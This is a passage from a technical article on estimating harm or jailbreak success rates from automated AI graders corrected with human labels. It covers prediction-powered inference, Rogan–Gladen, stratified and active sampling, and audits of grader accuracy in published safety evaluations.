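Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. There is a short way to see why. The bias equation holds exactly within the labelled sample if the measured error rates come from that sample:

F̄ₘ = (1 − q0) + J·Ȳ

Solving this for Ȳ and subtracting it from the Rogan–Gladen estimate gives

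θ̂ = Ȳ + (1/J)·(F̄ₙ − F̄ₘ).

So with a random labelled sample, Rogan–Gladen is the same weighted estimator with λ set to 1/J, which is 1.25 for the example's grader. The best weight, λ*, is always below 1, because the gap between the harmful shares of flagged and unflagged responses can't exceed 1. The Rogan–Gladen weight is above 1 for any imperfect grader that beats chance. PPI's weight of 1 lies between the two, and variance increases as the weight moves away from λ* in either direction, so PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen.

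| Method | Weight λ | Standard error, in points | Estimate when the sample has too many flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.1 | 28.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.64 | 2.1 | 25.4% |
| PPI | 1 | 2.5 | 24.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 3.0 | 23.0% |

The weights differ more when the grader is weak. If J is 0.2, Rogan–Gladen multiplies any chance difference between the labelled and unlabelled responses by five, even though the grader's verdicts should get almost no weight.

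Chen and colleagues compared these methods in simulations. Each run had 2,000 responses, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. Intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were nearly identical, and typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. All the corrected methods had coverage close to the intended 90%, although Rogan–Gladen's coverage was often higher when there were few labels. With about 20 labels, its estimates were also noticeably biased.

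These simulated graders are poor by the standards of safety testing. For the better grader in the running example, the PPI++ interval is only 13% narrower than the PPI interval and 28% narrower than the Rogan–Gladen interval. The methods rank in the same order, but the choice between PPI and PPI++ matters less with a good grader.

Chen and colleagues then tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, for three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted which answer people had preferred. The researchers used a random 10% of the votes as labels, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the average widths of the 90% intervals:

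| Method | Average width, in points |
|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0 to 100% is useless. The comparison doesn't include an interval computed from the human labels alone. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, which give an ordinary 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than any of the corrected intervals. These graders predicted votes badly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and their predictions added nothing useful even with the best correction.

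Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the labelled sample contains extra harmful responses, because PPI would then subtract the wrong mean error. It can also be more precise if a large earlier study measured the grader's error rates accurately and those rates still apply, since its standard error with exact rates is 1.4 points, lower than that of PPI++. In a summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues therefore describe the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

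### A Bayesian version

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the variance formulas with random sampling by computer. The evaluator uses the data to build a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, then draws a value from each distribution and combines the values into one estimate. The evaluator repeats the drawing and combining 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

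For yes-or-no graders they recommend what they call a chain rule estimate, which has the same form as the weighted average. The running example needs three distributions:

- the share of responses that the grader flags, Beta(540.5, 1,260.5);
- the harmful share among flagged responses, Beta(45.5, 15.5);
- the harmful share among unflagged responses, Beta(5.5, 135.5).

Each parameter is an observed count plus one half, the usual choice when nothing is known about the share beforehand. The resulting interval is about 21% to 29%, the same as with PPI++.

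Hofer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals for the plain PPI estimator were virtually identical to the ordinary ones. The Bayesian method is useful because it is easy to adapt to new situations. If the grader can also answer "unsure", for example, the evaluator adds a third group with its own harmful share and doesn't have to derive a new variance formula. The method also never treats an observed rate of zero as exact, which helps when there are few labels.

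### Small labelled samples

The usual PPI interval relies on a normal approximation and an estimated variance, so it fails in the same way as the Wald interval. In the earlier example, the grader was correct on all 40 labeled items, 10 of them harmful, so the estimated variance of its errors is zero. The PPI interval is then 23.1% to 26.9%, the same as Rogan–Gladen's delta-method interval.

The original paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues contains a safer method, which builds separate intervals for the mean error and the raw rate and then adds them. The 5% risk of missing the true value is split between the two intervals. If 4% goes to the mean error, 40 labels without a disagreement imply that the grader and people disagree on at most 7.7% of responses, so the mean error is at most 7.7 points in either direction. The remaining 1% goes to the raw rate, which gives 25% plus or minus 2.5 points.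 The combined interval of 15% to 35% is wide, but the 40 labels alone would give 14% to 40%.

The evaluator also has to estimate the PPI++ weight from the same few labels. Errors in the weight add noise that the usual standard error doesn't include. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on the human labels alone only if the correlation between labels and predictions is above 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20. The example's grader has a correlation of 0.76, well above both, but a poor grader's correlation might fall below the threshold.

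To handle the unstable weight, Arawjo pulls the estimate towards a target, also calculated from the labels, and accounts for the weight's sampling error in the interval. Arawjo's software does not apply a PPI correction with fewer than 15 human labels. That cutoff is a rule of thumb, and it would be too low if only one or two of the 15 responses were harmful.

### What must be true of the labels

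PPI is guaranteed to be unbiased, whatever the grader's quality, only if the labelled responses are a random draw from the same responses that the published rate describes. If people in the running example labelled only flagged responses, they would find 25% of them harmless, and the evaluator would subtract 25 points from the raw rate and report 5%. The evaluator can sample some responses more heavily if they set each response's chance of selection in advance and reweight the results.

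Labels left over from an earlier study usually aren't a random sample of the responses being graded. The labels used for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark covered far fewer requests than the published rates did, and a different set of models, so the grader's average error on the labeled responses could be quite different from its average error on the responses used to calculate those rates.

Annotators may skip responses that they find distressing or can't judge, which would leave a labeled sample that is no longer random. The skipped responses are probably more harmful than average. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of getting a label depends on the label itself, every method they tested is biased, including using the human labels alone. The evaluator should therefore count the skipped responses and check how much the rate would change if all of them were harmful.

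Comparing models requires a separate correction for each one. The earlier pair of models had the same true rate of 25% but raw rates of 30% and 33%. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both gives a mean error of 6.5 points. Subtracting that from both rates gives 23.5% and 26.5%, which preserves the false three-point difference. Mozer derives this bias for experiments with a treatment group and a control group, and notes that collecting more labels does not reduce it. The remedy is to draw a random sample from each model's responses and estimate each mean error separately, although each correction then rests on fewer labels.

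The other condition is that nobody has trained or adjusted the grader on the labels used for the correction. Suppose an evaluator reads the 15 false flags in the running example and rewrites the grader's prompt until eight of them disappear. In the worst case, the new wording fixes those eight responses and no others. The mean error on the labelled sample falls from five points to one, but the grader still flags 30% of the unlabelled responses, so the corrected rate is 29% instead of 25%. Song and colleagues found the same problem when they reused the training data of a model that predicts house prices from satellite images. The intervals were too narrow to contain the true value as often as they should have.

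Setting aside some labels for adjusting the grader solves this but leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a way to use every label for both purposes. The evaluator divides the labels into, say, five parts, trains a grader on four of them, measures its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used to measure errors. The paper's intervals were consistently narrower than those from a single split. The method works for a trained classifier or an automated search for a good prompt, but not for a person rewriting a prompt by hand, because they can't forget the responses they saw in other rounds.

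Song and colleagues warn that the data rarely show whether either condition has failed, so evaluators have to ensure both through the study's design. This means fixing the grader's model version, prompt and cutoff first, then generating and grading all the responses, and only then using a random number generator to pick which ones people will label.

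## Choosing which responses people should label

A random draw can give some responses a higher chance of selection than others. Before anyone reads a response, the evaluator knows the grader's verdict on it and usually also knows the request, the attack and the model that produced it. Using this information to choose which responses people label can narrow the interval as much as a better estimator does. But the labeled responses are then no longer representative of the full set, and an evaluator who doesn't account for this can publish an estimate further from the truth than the raw rate.

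### Stratified sampling and Neyman's rule

Stratified sampling divides the responses into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Let W be a group's share of all responses and ȳ the share of its labelled responses that people call harmful. The estimate adds up the groups in proportion to their true sizes:

θ̂ = Σ W·ȳ

If a group gets m_h labels and its human labels have standard deviation S, the variance of the estimate is

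Σ W²·S²/m_h.

For yes-or-no labels, S is √(r(1 − r)), where r is the harmful share of the group. Differences between groups don't add to this variance, because the evaluator fixes how many labels each group gets. In the running example, a simple random sample of 200 could contain 68 flagged responses instead of 60, whereas stratifying fixes that number in advance.

Proportional allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size, here 60 flagged and 140 unflagged responses. The standard error is 2.1 points, the same as for PPI++ on a simple random sample. PPI++ corrects afterwards for the imbalance that proportional allocation prevents, so using both barely reduces the error further.

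Unequal allocation can do better. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the variance is smallest when each group's labels are proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

m_h = m·W·S / Σ W·S

A group of responses should get more labels if it is large or if the human labels within it vary a lot. If people would call every response in a group harmless, one label would be enough.

| Group | Share W | Harmful share | S | W·S | Labels |
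|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.30 | 75% | 0.433 | 0.130 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 0.70 | 3.6% | 0.186 | 0.130 | 100 |

With 100 labels in each group, the variance is 0.00034. Treating the 2,000 responses as a sample of the model's behaviour adds 0.00005, because another 2,000 would contain a slightly different share of flagged responses. Together, these give a standard error of 2.0 points. Proportional allocation would need about 240 labels to match it.

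The even split is no accident of this example. Written in terms of the grader's error rates, Neyman's rule sets the ratio of flagged to unflagged labels at

√( q1(1 − q0) ) : √( (1 − q1)q0 ).

How labels should be divided between flagged and unflagged responses doesn't depend on the true rate of harm. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, people should label equal numbers of each. If it misses harm more often than it raises false alarms, they should label more unflagged responses. Lee and colleagues' rule instead divides labels between truly harmful and truly harmless responses. An even split between flagged and unflagged responses helps more when harm is less common. At a true rate of 5%, it cuts the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.0, as much as doubling the labels would.

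Neyman's rule needs each group's standard deviation, which the evaluator has to guess or estimate from a pilot. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result that a small pilot can make the rule less efficient than a plain balanced split. In the running example, a pilot of 20 unflagged responses has a 48% chance of finding no harmful ones. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would give that group no further labels. With 180 flagged and only 20 unflagged labels, the standard error is 3.1 points, about what people would get without a grader. A 130–70 split hardly increases the standard error, so it is safer to stay near an even split than to aim for the exact optimum.

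### Pooling a balanced sample without weights

Many audits sensibly label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, but then compute every statistic as if the pooled labels came from a simple random sample. In the running example, 100 flagged responses would contain 75 harmful ones on average, and 100 unflagged responses would contain 3.6. The pooled sample would therefore be 39% harmful, while the true rate is 25%.

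To correct for this, the evaluator weights each label by the inverse of the probability that its response was selected. People labelled one in six flagged responses and one in fourteen unflagged ones, so each label on a flagged response represents six responses and each label on an unflagged response represents fourteen.

| Cell | Labels | Weight | Estimated number in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
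| Harmful, flagged | 75 | 6 | 450 |
| Harmful, missed | 3.6 | 14 | 50 |
| Harmless, flagged | 25 | 6 | 150 |
| Harmless, unflagged | 96.4 | 14 | 1,350 |

The last column reproduces the hidden counts for all 2,000 responses, and every rate computed from it is right on average.

| Statistic | Pooled without weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 39% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity | 79% | 90% |
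| Agreement | 86% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |

Without weights, sensitivity looks too high because all the misses are among the unflagged responses, and the sample contains too few of those. Specificity looks too low because the sample has too many flagged responses, which include all the false alarms. Precision (the harmful share of flagged responses) and the harmful share of unflagged responses need no weights, because each involves only one group and every response within a group had the same chance of selection. Any statistic that combines the two groups, including Cohen's kappa, needs weights.

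The mistake also distorts the corrected estimates. With the unweighted error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula changes the raw 30% to 13%. Subtracting the unweighted mean error, as in PPI, gives 19%.

Weighting removes the bias, but the sensitivity estimate is still imprecise because it depends on the three or four harmful responses the grader missed that people happen to find. If they found four in 100 unflagged responses, the Wilson interval for the harmful share of unflagged responses would be 1.6% to 9.8%. The pool would then contain between 22 and 138 misses, and the sensitivity would be between 77% and 95%.

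### Labelling only flagged responses

Labeling only the responses the grader flagged gives a good estimate of precision, but no information about how much harm the grader missed. The appeal is that most of the harm is in the flagged responses, while the unflagged ones are mostly refusals. In the running example, the labels show that 75% of flagged responses are harmful, but the other 1,400 responses are unlabeled. The true rate of harm across all responses could therefore be anywhere from 22.5%, if those 1,400 are all harmless, to 92.5%, if they are all harmful.

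If people label only flagged responses, an evaluator can't estimate sensitivity, because its denominator includes the harmful responses that the grader missed. The evaluator can't estimate specificity either, because the total number of harmless responses is unknown. Labelling more flagged responses makes the estimate of precision more exact but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the other two measures. An evaluator can also make a grader look better by raising its cutoff, because precision will usually rise and nobody will label the additional harmful responses that the grader misses.

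Labeling a small sample of unflagged responses removes most of this uncertainty. A sample of 60 would contain about two harmful responses, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 10% on the harmful share of all unflagged responses. Under that bound, the harmful responses the grader missed add at most seven points to the 22.5%, compared with up to seventy without the sample.

### Two audits and their missing weights

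*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranked leading models by how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. Its grader flags a response only if GPT-5.4-mini scores it highly enough on each of three questions, about compliance, relevance and harmful content. To check the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses. They took 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which jailbreaks often succeeded, and balanced these between flagged and unflagged responses. They drew the other 200 at random, 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on which jailbreaks rarely succeeded.

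Across all 600 responses, the grader agreed with people on 89.0%. It missed 58 of 246 successful attacks (23.6%) and falsely flagged 8 of 354 failed ones (2.3%). It missed 20 of 60 successful attacks in biology (33%) and 5 of 44 in cybersecurity (11.4%). These figures combine flagged and unflagged responses, and only half of the design balanced the sample by verdict, so they need to be weighted before they describe the responses the grader actually scored.

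The counts for Grok and Gemini show how much this could matter. People called 188 of their 194 flagged responses harmful (97%), and 58 of their 206 unflagged ones (28%). Those two shares can stand roughly as they are, though the sample was also spread across kinds of harm and may not match their real mix. The miss rate depends on how often the grader flagged these models' responses before the balancing:

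| Share of responses flagged | Successful attacks missed | Failed attacks falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 54% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 72% | 0.5% |

The published miss rate holds for the two models only if the grader flagged about half of their responses. If it flagged fewer, it missed a larger share of the successes.

Weighting would probably not reverse the order of biology and cybersecurity. People found jailbreaks in 20 of the 40 unflagged biology responses but only 5 of the 97 unflagged cybersecurity responses, some of which probably came from the two resistant models. Weighting could still change the size of the gap, which can't be determined from the unweighted Wilson intervals (23% to 46% for biology, 5% to 24% for cybersecurity).

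The grader's misses matter for the ranking because Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a field. At a sensitivity of 67%, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average, which is below that threshold. The misses may partly explain why their random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four latest models. Hand-built attacks did reach the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be the whole explanation. Responses to a strong jailbreak may be more explicit and easier for the grader to recognise.

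The evaluator doesn't need to weight the 200 random responses if they analyze each model separately. After a second review, people found no successful attacks among the 100 responses from either model, so by the rule of three, each model's true attack success rate was at most about 3% under those attacks. Because there were no successful attacks, this half of the audit can't measure the grader's sensitivity on these two models. Timm and colleagues say that error rates are similar enough across models for the comparison to remain valid, but for missed attacks they could check this only on Grok and Gemini.

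That second review covered only the 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. It lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Some of this improvement may come from the procedure, because reviewing only disagreements can turn them into agreements but can't reveal new disagreements. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements in the same blind way would have shown how often the grader and the first label were both wrong.

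The second audit is in *Defense-as-Skill*, where Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) present a safeguard for AI agents that load add-on instructions called skills, some of which are malicious. They audited two graders, one used to build the test set and one used to score the results. For each grader, they drew equal numbers of cases it had judged successes and failures, then read the records of what the agent did.

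| Grader | Judged successes confirmed | Judged failures confirmed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the test set | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Scoring the results | 96% | 100% | 98% |

The first two columns need no weights because each describes a single verdict. The agreement figures are simple averages of those two columns, and would change with the share of attacks the grader judged successful. The second grader's agreement would be 99.6% at a raw attack success rate of 10%, about what the safeguard achieved, and 97.6% at a rate of 60%.

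The unweighted figure does little harm here, and the audit supports a simple correction. Multiplying the raw rate by the confirmed share lowers it from 48.2% to about 46% without the safeguard, and from 10.4% to about 10% with it. The 100% figure for judged failures is uncertain, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as zero error. If the audit had included 50 judged failures, for example, up to 6% of all judged failures could still have been successes. At a raw rate of 10%, those missed successes could raise the true rate by more than five points, far more than the correction for false alarms lowers it.

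### Strata from the grader's confidence

Many graders can give a score or a probability as well as a verdict. Responses given a 51% and a 99% probability of being harmful are both flagged, but people will disagree with the grader far more often on the first kind. Sorting responses into several groups by score separates these cases.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined such groups with PPI++ in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. Their method, StratPPI, computes a PPI++ estimate within each group, with a separate weight λ for the grader, and averages the estimates in proportion to group size. They prove that when human labels are also allocated in proportion to group size, StratPPI's large-sample variance is never higher than that of ordinary PPI++, and is equal only if neither the average human label nor the average grader score differs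 between groups.

For unequal allocation they adapt Neyman's rule. What matters is now how much the human labels vary after the correction, so each group's labels are proportional to

W × the standard deviation of (Y − λF).

Here F is the grader's score and Y is the human label. The standard deviation is unknown in advance, so the method estimates it from the grader's confidence. If the grader gives a response a 50% probability of harm, the response counts as very uncertain, while one at 99% counts as nearly certain. Badly calibrated confidence makes the allocation inefficient, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because the evaluator still weights each group by its true size.

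Fisch and colleagues tested this with ten groups. Compared with human labels alone, PPI++ narrowed the intervals by about 10% on summaries, 20% on answers with cited evidence and 25% on photographs of galaxies. StratPPI narrowed them by up to 20%, 30% and 35%, respectively. On the summaries, 300 labels with a grader gave about the same precision as 600 labels without one. The guarantees hold only for large samples, and the evaluator has to define the groups before collecting the labels.

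Those results combine the gain from grouping with the gain from correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They hid the human labels in four existing datasets and revealed only the ones each method selected, usually a quarter of them. Dividing responses into ten groups by score and sampling from each in proportion to its size, with no correction, cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38% on data where people compared two answers. For one system in a question-answering dataset, the error fell by two thirds. Adding the best possible linear correction to the grouping removed only another 1% to 5%.

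Corrections without score groups achieved about the same gains as grouping did. The two are therefore largely substitutes, as in the running example, and the main reason to stratify is that it is simpler and needs no fitted weight.

Allocation by the grader's confidence was much less dependable. It reduced the error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system. For that system, the grader gave the answers in its top group scores of almost 1, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to 5. People accepted only 77% of those answers, and the rule had removed most of the labels that would have revealed the grader's overconfidence. A safety grader would cause the same problem if it confidently gave a new kind of harmful response a score near 0.

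Making the grader's probabilities less extreme before applying the rule helped in 20 of 27 cases, mostly by moving the allocation back towards proportional. Liu and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from a pilot and pulling the result towards the confidence-based split. This lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on the comparison data. The ordinary 95% intervals for the question-answering systems also covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups.

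Using more groups does not always reduce the error. With 100 labels and one dataset split into 40 groups, 30 of the groups had two labels each, and the error was higher than with 20 groups.

### A separate probability for each response

Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), goes further and gives each response its own chance of selection. Let f be the grader's probability that a response is harmful and π the probability that people will label it. The evaluator averages f over all N responses and adds a correction from the labelled ones:

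θ̂ = (1/N)·[ Σ f + Σ (Y − f)/π ]

The second sum includes only labelled responses. A response with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times if selected, so over many draws every response's error counts once on average. This makes the estimate unbiased for any grader and any choice of probabilities, as long as none is zero. Survey statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The weights of 6 and 14 in the balanced sample are a simple case.

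*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) gives the variance of the correction when each response is drawn independently:

(1/N²)·Σ (Y − f)²·(1 − π)/π

For a fixed expected number of labels, the variance of the estimate is smallest when π, the probability of labelling a response, is proportional to the size of the grader's error, |Y − f|, where Y is the human label and f is the grader's predicted probability. This error is unknown before labelling, so the method uses √(f(1 − f)) instead, which is the typical error if the grader's probabilities are right. This is Neyman's rule with each response treated as its own group.

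The substitute fails when the grader is confident and wrong. If the real chance of harm is p, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)², and the rule leaves out the second term. Responses that the grader gets confidently wrong therefore have a very small π, which gives them a very large weight if they are sampled.

Suppose the running example's pool contains ten harmful responses that the grader is almost certain are harmless, so each has a 1-in-500 chance of selection. About 98% of samples would include none of them. The estimate would then be half a point too low, and the data would not show the error. In the other 2%, each one selected would count 500 times and add 25 points to the estimated rate. These ten responses contribute 3.5 points to the standard error, more than the total standard error for 200 ordinary human labels. An interval computed from a sample that included none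 of them would not account for this contribution.

The usual protection is to mix the active probabilities with uniform ones. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses

τ·π + (1 − τ)·m/N,

where m is the number of labels and τ is between 0 and 1. With τ at one half and 200 labels for 2,000 responses, no response has less than a 5% chance of selection and no label counts more than 20 times. The ten hidden responses would then add only 0.7 points to the standard error.

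*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that a poor uncertainty score makes the estimate less efficient but not invalid, since the estimator corrects for the actual sampling probabilities. The correction does remove bias, but an interval can still fail in a sample of ordinary size, as the example of the ten hidden responses shows. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a version designed to handle unreliable uncertainty scores. When Liu and colleagues adapted it to their question-answering data, it beat uniform sampling for 18 of 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling within score groups for only four. Most evaluators probably don't need to give each response its own sampling probability.

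### Picking a subset to measure reliability

Other work uses the labels to measure how closely a grader's ratings agree with people's, rather than to estimate a harm rate. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derived a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the intraclass correlation between grader and human ratings. They also tested seven ways of choosing which responses to label, and report up to 41% better precision than random sampling.

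A follow-up by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, uses other language models as stand-ins for people. The method works as follows:

1. Have several other models rate every response, and compute how well the grader agrees with them over the whole pool.
2. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
3. Compute the same agreement within each subset, and keep the subset where it comes closest to the figure for the whole pool.
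4. Have people label that subset, and report the grader's agreement with them.

On 15 sets of human ratings, with 5 to 50 labels each, the method's estimates of agreement had 18.7% less error on average than estimates from random subsets. The method needed 32.5% fewer labels to match the accuracy of random selection. Its average error was lower in 84% of the comparisons, but its error was lower in only 54% of individual trials, so an evaluator who runs it once has little more than an even chance of getting a better estimate than with random selection.

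It also gives up the guarantee of random selection. The evaluator chooses the subset to match the pool, so the responses have no known selection probabilities and the usual confidence intervals don't apply. If the other models share the grader's blind spots, a subset can match the pool closely and still contain too few of the responses that the grader gets wrong. Unell and colleagues accept some bias to lower the total error, which is reasonable when people can label only ten responses and the aim is to discard bad graders early.

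Their comparison with stratified sampling is less informative than it looks. The stratified version took equal numbers of responses at each grader score and then computed agreement without weights, which is the same mistake as pooling a balanced sample. Also, the ratings were for summaries, stories and medical text, mostly on scales of several points, and none were safety verdicts.

For an attack success rate, stratified sampling already gives the same result as this method. Stratifying by the grader's verdict with proportional allocation produces a subset in which the grader flags the same share of responses as in the whole pool, and it keeps the selection probabilities known.

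## How many human labels a grader can save

An evaluator with human labels can average them and ignore the grader. In the running example, people called 50 of 200 responses harmful, a rate of 25% with an interval of about 19% to 31%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, its interval comes from a formula that works in small samples, and the evaluator doesn't have to freeze a prompt before labelling starts. PPI++ narrows the interval to about 21% to 29%. One way to judge whether that justifies the extra work is to calculate how many human labels would give the same precision without the grader.

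### Effective sample size

Let m be the number of labelled responses, n the number with only a grader verdict, and N their total. C is the covariance between human label and verdict. Putting the best PPI++ weight into the estimator's variance gives

Var = [θ(1 − θ) − C²/((1 + m/n)·p(1 − p))]/m.

The correlation between human labels and verdicts is ρ = C/√(θ(1 − θ)·p(1 − p)), and 1/(1 + m/n) is the same as 1 − m/N. The variance is therefore

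Var = (θ(1 − θ)/m)·(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)).

The part before the dot is the variance of the human labels alone. The rest is the fraction of it that remains after the correction, so the effective sample size is

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)).

In the running example, ρ² is 0.15²/(0.1875 × 0.21), or about 0.57, and the 200 labels do the work of about 412.

Grading more responses raises the effective sample size only slightly. With unlimited verdicts it is m/(1 − ρ²), or 467 here, and only a better grader can raise it further.

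The formula also works for planning. Estimating a rate of 25% to within three percentage points takes about 800 human labels without a grader. With the example's grader, it takes about 445 labels if the test has 2,000 responses, and about 350 if it has 20,000.

For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² depends on the true rate as well as on the grader:

ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ)/(p(1 − p))

At a true rate of 5%, the same grader has a ρ² of only 0.25, and 200 labels do the work of about 260.

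### A limit of twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader can often at most double the value of the labels. This limit applies when the grader's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score, meaning the share of its responses that are truly correct (or, in a safety test, truly safe). In that case, ρ² is at most one half, and the effective sample size is at most 2m.

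The limit applies to every unbiased estimator whose only information about the responses is a random labelled sample and any number of further yes-or-no verdicts. Dorner and colleagues show this with the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have with given data. For this problem, the bound equals the variance of PPI++ with the best weight, so no other unbiased correction can do better. The theorem doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as constrained maximum likelihood.

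The rest of the proof is about how large ρ² can be. In a safety test, the condition means that the grader's error rate is at least as high as the rate of harmful responses. For a fixed number of errors, ρ² depends on how they divide between misses and false flags. By calculus, ρ² is largest either when the grader catches every harmful response or when it misses every one.

Catching every one is better. All the errors are then false flags, and there are at least as many of them as there are harmful responses, so at most half of the flagged responses are harmful. If the numbers are equal, the formula for ρ² gives

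ρ² = (1 − 2θ)/(2(1 − θ)),

which approaches one half as harm becomes rare but never exceeds it. At a true rate of 5% it is 0.47, so even this ideal pattern of errors makes each label worth only 1.9.

A more accurate grader has a higher limit. If its error rate is ε times the rate of harmful responses, with ε below 1, the limit is 2/ε. In the example, the grader is wrong on 10% of responses and 25% of responses are harmful, so ε is 0.4 and the limit is five times the labels. The actual gain is 2.3 times, even with unlimited grader verdicts.

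Dorner and colleagues then measured ρ² on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The possible gain stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a weaker model for which the theorem's condition may not hold. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted which of two chatbot answers experts would prefer, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

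Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts consistently helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the gain was below the limit of two in all 57 MMLU subjects.

### Whether the limit applies to harm grading

To grade an MMLU answer without a key, a model has to answer the question itself, so a model that is worse at the exam is also worse at grading it. The theorem's condition therefore holds whenever the evaluated model is stronger than the grader. Harm grading is different because a grader that couldn't write working malware may still recognise that another model has agreed to write some, and developers can train a classifier specifically for this. Dorner and colleagues say that gains above a factor of two are possible when judging a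 task is much easier than doing it, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised grader.

How much easier it is to judge a response than to write one depends on the criterion. It takes little expertise to tell whether a model refused, but checking whether its instructions for making a toxin would work requires much of the knowledge needed to write them.

The graders that Wan and colleagues tested give some evidence. One annotator had labelled 48 of the 1,040 responses harmful, so the theorem's condition holds for any grader with at least 48 errors. These figures follow from the published counts, assuming unlimited verdicts:

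| Grader | Errors | ρ² | Value of one label | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Refusal phrases | 34 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale | 32 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 80 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.0 |

Four of the five graders make few enough errors that the limit of two does not apply to them, but only Llama Guard 3's gain is clearly above two. These estimates are rough because they are based on 48 harmful responses.

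The condition becomes harder to avoid as models get safer. If Llama Guard 3 kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its errors would outnumber the harmful responses of any model whose true rate of harmful responses was below about 2%. At a true rate of 1%, one human label would be worth 1.4. The limit therefore applies to the safest models because they give fewer harmful responses than even an accurate grader makes errors, not because they are more capable than the grader.

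### Rogan–Gladen against human labels alone

Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than simply averaging the same human labels. They assumed unlimited verdicts, so that only the labels contribute noise. With a random labelled sample, Rogan–Gladen is the weighted estimator with a weight of 1/J, and its variance simplifies to

(θ(1 − θ)/m)·(1/ρ² − 1).

This is smaller than the variance of the human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. The correction therefore loses to the plain average whenever Dorner and colleagues' condition holds, and it can lose in other cases too. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive gives these ranges:

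| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which Rogan–Gladen is more precise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

To place real graders on this map, they estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving an old model called Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat the human votes alone at any win rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers, only GPT-4.1-mini of the four graders was accurate enough.

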